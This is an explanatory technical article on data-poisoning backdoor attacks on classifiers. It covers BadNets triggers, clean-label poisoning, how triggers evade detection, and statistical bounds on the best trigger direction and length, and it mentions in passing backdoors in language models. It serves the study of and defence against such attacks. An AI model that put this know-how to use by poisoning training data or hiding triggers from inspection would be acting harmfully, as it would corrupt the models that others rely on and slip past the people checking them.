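# Data poisoning backdoors and the decision boundary: clean-label geometry and the detectability of visible triggers

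## Backdoors, triggers and decision boundaries

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a few altered examples to the data on which someone else will train a machine-learning model. The trained model handles ordinary inputs about as well as any other, but it gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, though NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also lists backdoors in audio, text and malware detection in its taxonomy of attacks.

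### Classifiers and their boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list. The simplest case to picture has two classes and two numbers per input, so that every input is a point in the plane. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) simulate two such classes, one centered at (−3, 0) and the other at (3, 0). Each class has a variance of 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. When the two classes are equally common, no classifier is more accurate than one that divides the plane at the vertical line through zero and assigns each side to the class centered there. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one predicted class to another. Because the classes overlap, about 4 percent of each still falls on the wrong side.

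A training algorithm receives only a sample of labelled points from the clouds (100 in this simulation) and places the boundary to fit their labels. An attacker who can add labelled points to the sample therefore has some influence over where the boundary goes.

Image classifiers do the same in many more dimensions. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so an input is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and the boundary is a surface dividing that space among ten digits. The network's earlier layers reduce the 784 pixel values to 512 numbers. Its last layer turns those into ten scores, and the network predicts the digit with the highest score. The 512 numbers form the input's learned representation, the vector the network computes just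 before the final classification layer. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) writes such a classifier as f = g ∘ φ, where the feature extractor φ turns an input x into its representation z = φ(x), and the final layer g turns z into a class.

The final layer gives class k the score w_k · z + b_k, a weighted sum of the entries of the representation z plus a constant. Classes i and j tie wherever (w_i − w_j) · z + (b_i − b_j) = 0, so the boundary between them is flat in the space of representations, however irregular it is in the space of pixels. Distances also differ between the two spaces. Two photographs that differ in a handful of pixels can have representations that are far apart, and two with almost no pixel values in common can have nearly the same representation. Where a poisoned example lies relative to the clean ones therefore depends on whether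 the comparison uses pixels or representations.

### One backdoor from start to finish

The best-known experiment in *BadNets* concerns road signs. Gu and colleagues started from a standard network that finds signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. Its data set held 8,612 photographs of US signs. To plant the backdoor, they copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the lower part of each sign, and changed the labels from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the original training set, including the correctly labelled stop signs, plus the altered copies. The yellow square distinguished the stop signs labelled "speed limit" from those labelled "stop", so the network had to learn to detect it to fit both groups.

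In the standard terminology, the yellow square is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class, and each stop-sign photograph with a square added is a carrier. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned.

At test time the attacker puts a yellow square on a stop sign that the network has never met. In the experiment, the backdoored network took 90.3 percent of stamped stop signs for speed limits. Its average accuracy on unstamped signs was 89.3 percent, against 90.0 percent for a network trained without poison. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network called it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

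Those percentages are the two things that nearly every paper on backdoors measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants it to stay high, because a victim who tests the model on clean data will then find nothing amiss. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

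Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where T adds the trigger to x, t is the target class and y is the true class of x. The condition after the bar is easy to overlook. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey, give a formula without it, which counts inputs that belonged to the target class all along. Take ten equally common classes and a flawless model on which the trigger has no effect at all: its success rate is 0 percent with the condition and 10 percent without. Small differences between papers may mean very little for this reason. The 90.3 percent for the yellow square is narrower than either formula, since it covers stop signs only.

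Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual classes. In the yellow-square network, clean accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3 to 82.9 percent, while accuracy on warning signs rose slightly. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell to 76.3 percent. A victim who compared each class against an honestly trained network might have become suspicious, but few victims have such a network.

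The attack worked even better on handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without poisoned data, and at most 0.09 percent of stamped digits failed to receive the attacker's label. Adding more stamped images to the training set made the backdoor more reliable but increased the error on clean digits. The attack succeeded when stamped images amounted to only 10 percent of the training set.

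### What the attacker controls

Gu and colleagues assume a powerful attacker, a firm that trains the network for the customer and can do so however it likes. In several of their digit attacks, they had to change the step size or the batch size to get training to converge. Poisoning in the stricter sense gives the attacker much less control. In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can corrupt some of the training data but can't tamper with the training procedure. The victim chooses the architecture and the loss function and runs the training. After training, the attacker can only give the model triggered inputs.

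This weaker attacker is more plausible in many settings. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, distinguish outsourced training from cases where users train or fine-tune a model themselves on data from sources they can't vouch for. In those cases, the attacker needs to poison only the data, and not necessarily much of it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked face-recognition systems while assuming no knowledge of the model or the rest of the training set. About 50 poisoned images in a set of around 600,000 gave a success rate above 90 percent.

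An attacker can know how a model is trained without controlling the training process. Turner and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who knows the architecture and training method but has no control over the training itself.

In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes examples from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them as the target class, as with the stop signs. In clean-label poisoning, the altered examples come from the target class and keep their correct label. The clean-label version of the road-sign attack would put yellow squares on speed-limit signs and leave them labelled "speed limit". It is surprising that this could work at all, since the labels are correct. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks (2024)* notes that clean-label attacks need a higher poisoning rate than dirty-label attacks and still succeed less often.

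Definitions of clean-label poisoning differ slightly. In NIST's definition, the attacker controls the examples but not their labels, as when malware writers submit files that antivirus software then labels. Turner and colleagues instead require that the labels look correct to a person. An attacker who could change labels may still prefer to leave them alone because people check them.

A clean-label attacker can poison only images from the target class, so the poisoning rate can be measured against either that class or the whole training set. In a set of 50,000 images split evenly over ten classes, 500 clean-label poisons make up 10 percent of the target class but 1 percent of the whole set, and a paper may quote either figure.

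### Two attacks that are easy to confuse with a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that an already trained model misclassifies it, without any poisoning of the training data. In the two-class plane, moving the point (1, 0) a little more than one unit to the left takes it across the boundary and flips the prediction, but the boundary does not move. A backdoor attacker instead changes the boundary, by causing the victim's own training run to form a new section of it around inputs that carry the trigger.

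Gu and colleagues compare their stickers with an earlier attack that also put stickers on stop signs but assumed the network had been trained honestly. The earlier attacker had to search for a pattern that happened to fool the network. A poisoner can instead choose the mark, such as a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, because training on the poisoned data teaches the network to respond to it. An attacker could also combine the two methods by poisoning the data with a mark that already pushes inputs toward an existing boundary.

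Targeted poisoning, like a backdoor attack, corrupts the training data, but it uses no trigger. It is meant to change how the network classifies one particular unaltered input, whereas a working trigger affects any input that carries it. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) retrained the last layer of an existing network to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 photographs plus a single poisoned one. To make the network classify a particular fish as a dog, for example, they used a poisoned photograph that looked like a dog and was labelled "dog", but whose learned representation almost coincided with that of the fish. After retraining, the network classified the fish as a dog. The attack worked in all 1,099 runs, each with a different target image, and average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percent.

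### Visible, mislabelled, unusual

A defender who inspects a poisoned training set before training might see the trigger in an image, notice that an image has the wrong label, or calculate that an example is a statistical outlier. Writing on backdoors often conflates these three kinds of detection, which require different evidence.

Whether a trigger is visible depends on human perception, so researchers can test it with human participants. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation (2026)* describes a test in which 20 participants tried to pick the one poisoned image in each set of five. They did no better than guessing, even though the researchers had briefed them on what triggers typically look like. A trigger can also be in plain view without raising suspicion. Chen and colleagues used a pair of ordinary reading glasses as one of their triggers, and few people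 would take glasses on a face for an attack.

A wrong label can also make a poisoned image detectable, and this has little to do with the trigger. Turner and colleagues used the *BadNets* method to poison 100 of 50,000 training images, stamping the trigger on pictures of other things and labelling them "bird". They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to rank the whole set by loss, a measure of how badly an image fits its label. The 300 or so worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images. Even this very crude filter produced a concentration more than thirty times higher than in the whole set, though it missed some 80 poisoned images. It detected the mismatch between picture and label, so it would presumably have done about as well had the trigger been invisible.

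Being statistically unusual is a separate property. An example is statistically unusual if it differs from other examples with the same label, in pixels or in learned representations, and distribution-based detection looks for this difference. In the case of the single-pixel trigger on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner containing the trigger is always dark in clean images. A person looking through thousands of digits could easily miss one bright dot, but a program that tabulated the values of each pixel would find it immediately.

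The stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" has a visible sticker and an obviously false label, and it looks nothing like the other images labelled "speed limit". If the square is on a real speed-limit sign instead, the label is correct, but the sticker is just as visible. Nobody can tell by looking at the image whether it is still unusual among speed-limit signs, or by how much.

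Much of the literature assumes that visible triggers are easy to detect. Wang and colleagues remark in passing that people can find patch triggers by inspection. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation (2025)* describes three classic attacks as "relatively easy to detect because of their easily visible triggers". *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models (2026)* goes further and calls the static triggers of early attacks "easily detectable by human observers or automated detection systems", as though the same property made them detectable to both.

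The word "visible" is also imprecise here. Blend, one of the three classic attacks on that 2025 list, mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. It comes from Chen and colleagues, who described their patterns as hard for people to notice. A blended pattern's visibility depends on how strongly the attacker mixes it in, and it can differ between training and use. Turner and colleagues point out that an attacker may poison the training data with a faint version of the trigger and present the full-strength version later, when nobody is inspecting the images.

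The claim holds for human inspectors only if someone looks through the training images, which may number in the hundreds of thousands, notices the trigger, and finds it suspicious. It holds for automated detectors only if a visible trigger also makes the images containing it statistically unusual, even when every label is correct.

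## The poisoned distribution: where triggered examples lie among clean ones

Adding a trigger to a training example moves it to a new point. The examples around that point largely determine whether the backdoor works, and also affect how likely a defender is to notice the triggered example. In the two-class plane, simple algebra shows how far the example has to move and which direction makes the move shortest.

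### Two distributions in one training set

Wang and colleagues treat poisoning as a change in the distribution that supplies the training data. Each clean example has a probability ρ of becoming a poisoned one. If it does, the attacker adds a fixed vector η (the trigger) to the input and sets the label to the target class. The victim's training set is then, in effect, an ordinary random sample from the poisoned distribution

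μ_poi = (1 − ρ) μ_cl + ρ μ_bd.

Here μ_cl is the distribution of clean labelled examples, μ_bd is the distribution of triggered examples, which all have the target label, and ρ is the poisoning rate for the whole set.

This is dirty-label poisoning, except that the carriers come from every class, including the target class, whose examples keep their original label. With two equally common classes, half of the poison consists of target-class examples changed only by the trigger. Wang and colleagues' error on triggered inputs also includes target-class examples, so it isn't simply one minus the attack success rate.

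The mixture matters because the victim's algorithm correctly fits whatever distribution it is given. A better algorithm or a larger sample would only fit that distribution more closely, so it makes sense to ask what the best possible classifier for the poisoned distribution would predict.

### The denser group decides the label

Write ν₀ for the density of clean inputs in the target class and ν₁ for the density in the other class, and let the two classes be equally common. Leaving out a shared factor of one half, the examples at a point x come in these amounts:

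- clean examples of the other class: (1 − ρ) ν₁(x)
- clean examples of the target class: (1 − ρ) ν₀(x)
- poisoned examples: ρ [ν₁(x − η) + ν₀(x − η)]

The shift by η appears because a poisoned example now at x was at x − η before the attacker added the trigger. The probability that an example at x carries the other class's label is the amount of clean examples of that class at x, divided by the total amount of clean and poisoned examples there. The best prediction is the target class wherever this probability is below one half, which means wherever the poisoned and clean target examples together outnumber the clean examples of the other class.

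In Wang and colleagues' simulation the target class is the right-hand cloud, centered at (3, 0), and ρ is 0.2. Take an input at the exact center of the other class, (−3, 0), and add a trigger that points straight up, η = (0, s). The input lands at (−3, s). Vertical variance is 1/2, so the clean density of the other class at that height is e^(−s²) times its peak. The poisoned copy of the same cloud has moved up by s as well and is at its peak there. The clean target cloud is six units to the right and contributes almost nothing. The prediction flips when

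0.2 > 0.8 e^(−s²), or s² > ln 4 ≈ 1.39,

so a trigger longer than 1.18 is enough.

If the trigger points left, directly away from the target class, it shifts examples along the horizontal axis, where the variance is 3. The clean density falls only as e^(−s²/6) in that direction, so the condition becomes s² > 6 ln 4 and the trigger has to be longer than 2.88.

Both thresholds come to the same 1.67 standard deviations. For a trigger in any direction that leaves the input far from the clean target cloud, the condition is approximately

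ηᵀ Σ⁻¹ η > 2 ln((1 − ρ)/ρ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of each class. The left-hand side is the squared length of the trigger in standard deviations of the clean data, so a move of fixed length counts for more in a direction where clean data hardly vary. Clean examples with the competing label thin out sooner there, and a small number of poisoned ones can outnumber them.

A trigger that flips the class center flips only about half of the inputs around it. The table, calculated from the same densities, gives the share of all triggered inputs from the other class that the best possible classifier would assign to the target class.

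| Trigger length | Straight up (low variance) | Away from the target class (high variance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 3% |
| 3 | 97% | 53% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 84% |

The best boundary for the upward trigger of length 3 follows the old vertical line at zero, then bends left near the top and runs almost horizontally over the other class at a height of about 1.73. This height is slightly above the midpoint between the clean cloud and its poisoned copy because the poisoned examples are rarer. Few clean inputs reach it, so the misclassified share of the other class rises only from 4.2 percent to about 4.9 percent. With a leftward trigger of the same length, the share rises to about 12.5 percent because the poisoned examples lie among clean examples that the classifier should get right. In this example, a low-variance direction helps the attacker on both triggered and clean inputs.

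Other researchers have arrived at the same geometry. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on trigger design, scores a candidate trigger by how far it shifts the average image relative to the spread of clean images, because a shift of a given size is more distinctive in a direction where clean images vary little. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) also finds that the lowest-variance direction is best for a trigger, although it finds that the trigger strength that works best in training is finite.

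Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, find that the strength an attacker needs is proportional to 1/T, where T² = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v for a trigger in the direction v. T is again the length of the trigger in standard deviations. By this formula, a trigger in a high-variance direction needs more strength, although their commentary describes it as needing less.

### Bounds for a real learner

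A real victim has a finite sample and an imperfect algorithm. Wang and colleagues measure such a model's error by its risk, the average gap between the probability it predicts and the correct one. On clean inputs the correct probability is the one in the clean distribution. On triggered inputs it is certainty that the label is the target class. If the gap is the plain absolute difference, their upper bounds reduce to

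risk on clean inputs ≤ (r + h)/(1 − ρ),

risk on triggered inputs ≤ (r + h)/ρ.

The quantity r is the victim's ordinary learning error on the poisoned distribution. For many algorithms, it shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. The quantity h measures overlap as the probability that a clean example lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class center in the direction of the trigger, using the larger of the class values. A larger sample does not reduce h, which falls only with a longer trigger or a better direction.

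The divisors 1 − ρ and ρ are the clean and poisoned shares of the training data. At a poisoning rate of 5 percent, 1/(1 − ρ) is about 1.05 and 1/ρ is 20. A model could therefore have a small average error on the poisoned distribution and still do badly on triggered inputs, if its errors were concentrated there. At a high poisoning rate, the same could happen with clean inputs.

Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that some of the damage from overlap is unavoidable. The bounds depend on how dense the clean data still are at a distance of one trigger length from the center. If plenty of clean examples remain there, no amount of training data will let the model do well on both clean and triggered examples.

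The upper bounds are loose as numerical estimates. For the upward trigger of length 3, the overlap part of the bound on triggered inputs is about 1.4, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. At that length, the best classifier already assigns 97 percent of triggered inputs from the other class to the target. At length 5, the overlap part is still 0.39. The bounds are more useful for comparing directions and for finding how the required length changes with the amount of data.

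### The best direction and the required length

For Gaussian classes, Wang and colleagues conclude that among triggers of equal length, the attacker should choose the one along the direction in which the clean data have the smallest variance. This follows from h, because the probability that a point in a Gaussian cloud lies more than a given distance from the center is smallest along the narrowest axis. The density in the lower bound is also smallest there.

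Strictly, this shows that the smallest-variance direction minimizes both bounds, and the true risk could be lowest somewhere else between them. The bounds take little account of where the target class lies. A trigger that points toward it can get help from the existing boundary, and nothing in the formula for h reflects that. (The printed proof also has the attacker minimize ηᵀ Σ⁻¹ η where the argument requires the maximum. The stated direction is still the right one for the bounds.)

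For Gaussian data, a fixed poisoning rate and a trigger in the best direction, they show that the attack succeeds if the trigger's squared length is at least some constant times ln n, where n is the number of training examples, and fails if it is below some smaller constant times ln n. The required length is therefore of the order of the square root of ln n.

The required trigger length ‖η‖ grows with the size of the data set, n, because of how success is defined, not because backdoors become harder to plant. Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the poisoned model's risks on clean and triggered inputs both shrink at least as fast as the clean model's risk on clean inputs. Suppose the clean model's risk falls as n^(−γ). The overlap part of the poisoned model's risk is roughly e^(−‖η‖²/32σ²), where σ² is the smallest variance, and for a fixed trigger it doesn't change with n. For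 it to shrink as fast as n^(−γ), the trigger must satisfy ‖η‖² ≥ 32 σ² γ ln n. An upward trigger of length 3 would still take about 97 percent of the other class to the target however much data the victim collected, but it would eventually count as a failure by this definition.

The required length grows slowly with the number of training examples, n. Going from 100 examples to a million triples ln n, which raises the required length by a factor of about 1.7. The constants are much less precise. The proof guarantees success when the squared length is above 32 σ² γ ln n and failure when it is below 2 σ² γ ln n, so it guarantees neither over a fourfold range of lengths.

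Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, make the opposite objection to the same definition, that it is too permissive. It requires only that the ratio of the two risks stay below some constant, which can be so large that a backdoor with a thousand times the clean model's risk would still qualify.

Wang and colleagues show that if every clean example has the same value in some direction, any trigger in that direction succeeds, however short, because the triggered examples don't overlap with the clean ones. They offer this as an explanation of why triggers too faint for people to see can work, since high-dimensional data such as images often occupy only a small part of the available space.

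Zero spread is also convenient for a defender who happens to examine that direction, as with the always-dark corner pixel of the handwritten digits.

### The simulation and the image tests

To test the theory, Wang and colleagues trained a kernel smoother on samples from their two-class example. A kernel smoother predicts the label at a point by averaging the labels of the training examples, giving nearby ones more weight. They tried trigger lengths of 1, 3 and 5 at angles of 0, 45, 90, 135 and 180 degrees. They measured the angles from the direction that runs from the target class's center to the other class's center, so 0 degrees points away from the target class and 180 degrees points toward it. They tested each model on 1,000 inputs and repeated the whole experiment 20 times.

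Longer triggers reduced error on both clean and triggered inputs. Error on triggered inputs varied a lot with the angle and was lowest at 90 degrees, the low-variance direction. Clean error varied much less but was higher at small angles. That fits the calculation above, in which a trigger pointing away from the target puts poisoned examples among the clean examples of the other class.

The simulation is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Its low-variance axis is also perpendicular to the line between the class centers, so the experiment doesn't show which of those two properties made 90 degrees the best angle. A third arrangement with the low-variance axis tilted would have separated them. The upper bounds also hold only for triggers above a minimum length, which depends on how far they point away from the target. With centers six units apart, the minimum is 24 at 0 degrees and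 about 17 at 45 degrees. The longest trigger in the simulation was 5, so the theorem does not cover those two angles.

Wang and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of two standard image data sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). They replaced a square in the lower right corner, 2 × 2 pixels on the digits and 3 × 3 on the photographs, with a uniform value between 1 and 30 on a scale from 0 to 255. They then trained a ResNet, a common type of deep image network. Backdoor accuracy in the table is the share of patched images that the network classifies as the target class.

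| Pixel value of the patch | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, backdoor accuracy | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Wang and colleagues treat the patch's pixel value as the trigger's magnitude and conclude that larger triggers work better, in line with their theory. For the photographs, pixel value is a doubtful measure of magnitude because the patch replaces the original pixels. A pixel with the value 200 changes by 199 when the patch has the value 1, but by only 170 when the patch has the value 30. In photographs with a reasonably bright corner, the least effective patch in the table therefore makes the largest change. Something other than distance may explain the rise from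 0.87 to 0.99, perhaps how often clean photographs have nearly black corners.

The digits are a fairer test because their corners are black, so the value of the patch is exactly the size of the shift, and clean images have essentially no spread in that direction. By the zero-spread theorem, even a value of 1 should be enough, but it gave a backdoor accuracy of only 0.72 and lowered clean accuracy considerably. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the data grow without limit and the learner keeps improving. A network with a finite training run can evidently fail to learn a difference of 1 part in 255, even when clean images barely vary in that direction.

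Wang and colleagues also compared four attacks on CIFAR-10, measuring, in standard deviations, how much each changed every dimension of the data. One was the older *BadNets* patch, and the three newer attacks included WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch. The newer attacks made their largest relative changes in low-variance dimensions, but *BadNets* did not. Wang and colleagues see this as confirming that the newer attacks are more effective, but dividing by a small standard deviation makes any change look large, and square patches can already produce almost perfect backdoors.

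### The adaptability hypothesis

Several of the same researchers had earlier given a more general account of why poison can leave a model's ordinary behavior intact. In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that in an effective attack, adding the poisoned data hardly changes the model's predictions for the original data, provided that the two sets lie far apart. They derived the hypothesis from kernel methods and report that tests on deep networks, using standard image data and current attacks, supported it.

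In a kernel smoother, a training example's influence falls off with distance, at a rate set by the bandwidth. With the Gaussian kernel from the simulation, an example five bandwidths away has about four millionths of the weight it would have at zero distance, so distant poison barely affects predictions for clean inputs. The same distance also makes the trigger work, because there are hardly any clean examples near the poison to outweigh it. According to Peinemann and colleagues, Xian and colleagues proved for one Gaussian case that, with unlimited data, a strong enough trigger can make up for a small poisoning rate without harming clean predictions.

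Deep networks have no fixed kernel, and for them the hypothesis depends heavily on what "far apart" means. A digit with one bright dot in the corner is much closer in raw pixels to the same digit without the dot than two people's sevens are to each other, but it is infinitely far away when distance is measured in standard deviations of the corner pixel. Wang and colleagues read the hypothesis as a claim about distance in a probabilistic sense. They note that it doesn't quantify how effective a given attack will be, and they try to quantify this with their bounds.

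If the hypothesis is right, the attacker faces a tradeoff, because the separation that makes a backdoor effective also makes the poisoned examples easier to detect as outliers. In the plane, the upward trigger of length 3 puts poisoned examples 4.2 standard deviations from the cluster they came from. A defender who checked along that axis could easily find them, but one who had 784-pixel images and didn't know the trigger would have many possible axes to check.

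The plane also exaggerates how much the trigger contributes to detectability. A poisoned example from the other class has the target label but lies about 3.5 horizontal standard deviations from the center of the target class, and it would do so even without the trigger. Much of its oddity comes from the false label, and that part would disappear if the attacker poisoned only target-class examples.

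### What the theory assumes

The bounds require a constant trigger, meaning the same vector is added to every input. A bright pixel on a black background meets this requirement, but a yellow square on road signs photographed from different distances does not, nor does a warp, which changes each image differently. Wang and colleagues allow the input to be a learned representation instead of raw pixels, but the assumption rarely holds there either. A constant change in pixels does not generally produce a constant change in the representation, and a network trained on the poisoned data forms its representation partly in response to the trigger.

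Density also has to fall steadily with distance from each class center. Gaussian clouds satisfy this condition, and Wang and colleagues point out that it needs to hold only far from the center. But real classes can have more than one cluster. Suppose the other class had a second cluster at (−3, 3), as a class of road signs might have one group of photographs taken by day and another taken at night. An upward trigger of length 3 would move the poisoned examples into that cluster, where they would again compete with clean examples. A shorter trigger could then work better than a longer one, and variance alone would be a poor basis for choosing the trigger's direction.

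The victim's algorithm must also learn the poisoned distribution about as quickly as the clean one, which seems reasonable for a flexible method. But a linear classifier can't draw a boundary that runs vertically between the classes and then turns to pass over one of them, so it can't make the best predictions on the poisoned plane, even with unlimited data.

The most restrictive assumption in practice is probably a fixed poisoning rate. An attacker who contributes 50 images to an ever-growing collection has a rate that shrinks toward zero. Wang and colleagues leave this case open and conjecture that the outcome depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm. Their own test on handwritten digits, with a patch of value 5, gives an idea of the range that matters:

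| Poisoning rate | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Backdoor accuracy | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the poisoning rate ρ falls from 0.2 to 0.002 in the two-class plane, the upward trigger needed to make the best possible classifier flip the center of the other class grows only from 1.18 to 2.49. Even when just one example in 500 is poisoned, the poison can still outnumber clean examples in regions where clean examples are rare enough.

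Actual learners need stronger triggers. Seddik and Seddik solved a model in which the attacker poisons a fraction π of one Gaussian class. For a linear classifier, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2), so poisoning a hundredth as many examples requires a trigger ten times as strong. When they added a single quadratic unit aligned with the trigger, a simple stand-in for a network that learns its own features, the required strength grew only as π^(−1/4), so the same reduction requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. On simulated data fitted to handwritten threes and eights, with 1 percent of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time against the model with the quadratic unit and 15 percent against the linear one.

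Seddik and Seddik connect this to an experimental finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as its training set grows. Their result only partly explains that finding. With a constant number of poisoned examples, π shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the required trigger strength, which scales as π^(−1/4), still grows slowly with the size of the data set.

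Peinemann and colleagues took up Wang and colleagues' open question and proved that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor, with high probability, in linear models and in networks built from ReLU units (which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero). The attacker needs to know the size of the training set, a limit on how large clean inputs are and some details of the training, but none of the clean examples. The poisoned example is a very long vector in a random direction. In high dimensions, clean examples usually have only a small component in that direction, but the poisoned example has to outweigh the combined effect of all n of them. The length that guarantees success for a linear classifier therefore grows roughly in proportion to n.

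If the clean data have no component in some direction, they do not counteract a poisoned example placed along it. The required length then depends only on how strongly the training procedure penalizes large weights, and not on n. The poisoned linear classifier also classifies clean inputs exactly as an unpoisoned one would. In experiments on real data, Peinemann and colleagues reached a 100 percent success rate with examples far shorter than their worst-case guarantee requires. They did not study whether a defender could find the poisoned example.

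## How training turns poison into a new boundary

The best possible classifier for a poisoned distribution can bend its boundary wherever the labels make that optimal, but a trained model is limited by its fixed form, a finite sample and usually a penalty on large weights. The simplest case is a linear classifier. Its boundary is flat, so poisoned examples can only tilt or shift it.

### How far a trigger tilts a flat boundary

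In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn and colleagues calculate the tilt. Their clean data form two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, centered at μ for the target class and −μ for the other class. The attacker takes examples from the other class, amounting to a fraction φ of the whole training set, adds αv to each and relabels them as the target class. The unit vector v is the trigger's direction, and α is the trigger's strength in training. The classifier has a weight vector θ and predicts the target class whenever the score θ · x is positive.

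Two numbers summarize what such a model has learned. The benign alignment, h_μ = μ · θ, is the average score of a clean target-class example, and the other class averages −h_μ. The trigger alignment, h_v = v · θ, is the amount by which one unit of trigger raises the score. Adding a trigger of strength α_test to an input from the other class therefore raises its average score from −h_μ to α_test h_v − h_μ. Individual scores spread around that average with a standard deviation σ, so

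attack success rate = Φ( (α_test h_v − h_μ) / σ ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. By the same reasoning, clean accuracy is Φ(h_μ / σ).

The trigger alignment has a simple formula if training minimizes the squared gap between each score and its label (+1 or −1), plus a penalty on large weights. For a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, and with many dimensions and many examples,

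h_v = Aα / (B + Cα²),

with

- A = τφ g_vv [1 + 2τ(1 − φ) g_μμ]
- B = 1 + τ g_μμ
- C = τφ g_vv [1 + τ(1 − φ) g_μμ]

The factor g_vv is large when clean data vary little in the trigger's direction, and g_μμ is large when the classes are well separated relative to their spread. τ lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the ratio of input dimensions to examples grows. None of the three depends on α.

The imprint h_v grows in proportion to the trigger strength α while α is small, peaks at α² = B/C, and then shrinks as the α² term in the denominator dominates. With τ = 1, g_μμ = g_vv = 1 and φ = 0.05, values chosen for illustration rather than estimated from data, A = 0.145, B = 2 and C = 0.0975. The imprint then peaks at about 0.16 when α is about 4.5, and strengths of 1 and 20 both leave an imprint of about 0.07.

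Training only has to bring the poisoned examples' scores close to +1. With a strong trigger, a small weight in its direction is enough. At strength 20, for example, a weight of 0.07 adds 1.4 to the score. If the trigger is weak, the poisoned examples are hard to tell from the far more numerous clean examples of the other class, and the model gets most of them wrong.

When fewer examples are poisoned, the trigger must be longer to leave its largest imprint. Reducing φ from 0.05 to 0.005 moves the peak from 4.5 to about 14 and lowers its height to about 0.05. Flynn and colleagues have no comparably simple formula for logistic regression, the usual linear method for classification, but they prove that the imprint again peaks at a finite strength and then fades.

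### Why clean accuracy rises with trigger strength

When the trigger is very weak, the poison is little more than label noise, because the poisoned examples are essentially ordinary members of the other class with the target label. They conflict with the correctly labeled examples and reduce the benign alignment. As the trigger gets stronger, the model can fit the false labels using its weight along v, so they reduce its weight along μ less. In the worked example, h_μ rises from 0.45 at strength 0 to 0.485 at strength 20. However strong the trigger, h_μ stays below 0.487, whereas training on clean data alone would give 0.5.

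A classifier's accuracy depends on the ratio h_μ / σ rather than on h_μ alone, because multiplying every weight by the same number changes no prediction. With unlimited data, most of σ grows in proportion to h_μ. With limited data, the weights also contain random error from the particular training sample. This error adds a noise term to σ, which affects accuracy less when h_μ is larger.

Flynn and colleagues estimate the size of this noise for CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles. With 3,072 numbers per image and about 9,600 training images, the noise makes up roughly 20 percent of the variance of the scores, while the trigger's direction contributes less than half a percent. An analysis that assumed unlimited data would miss the noise and therefore the rise in accuracy.

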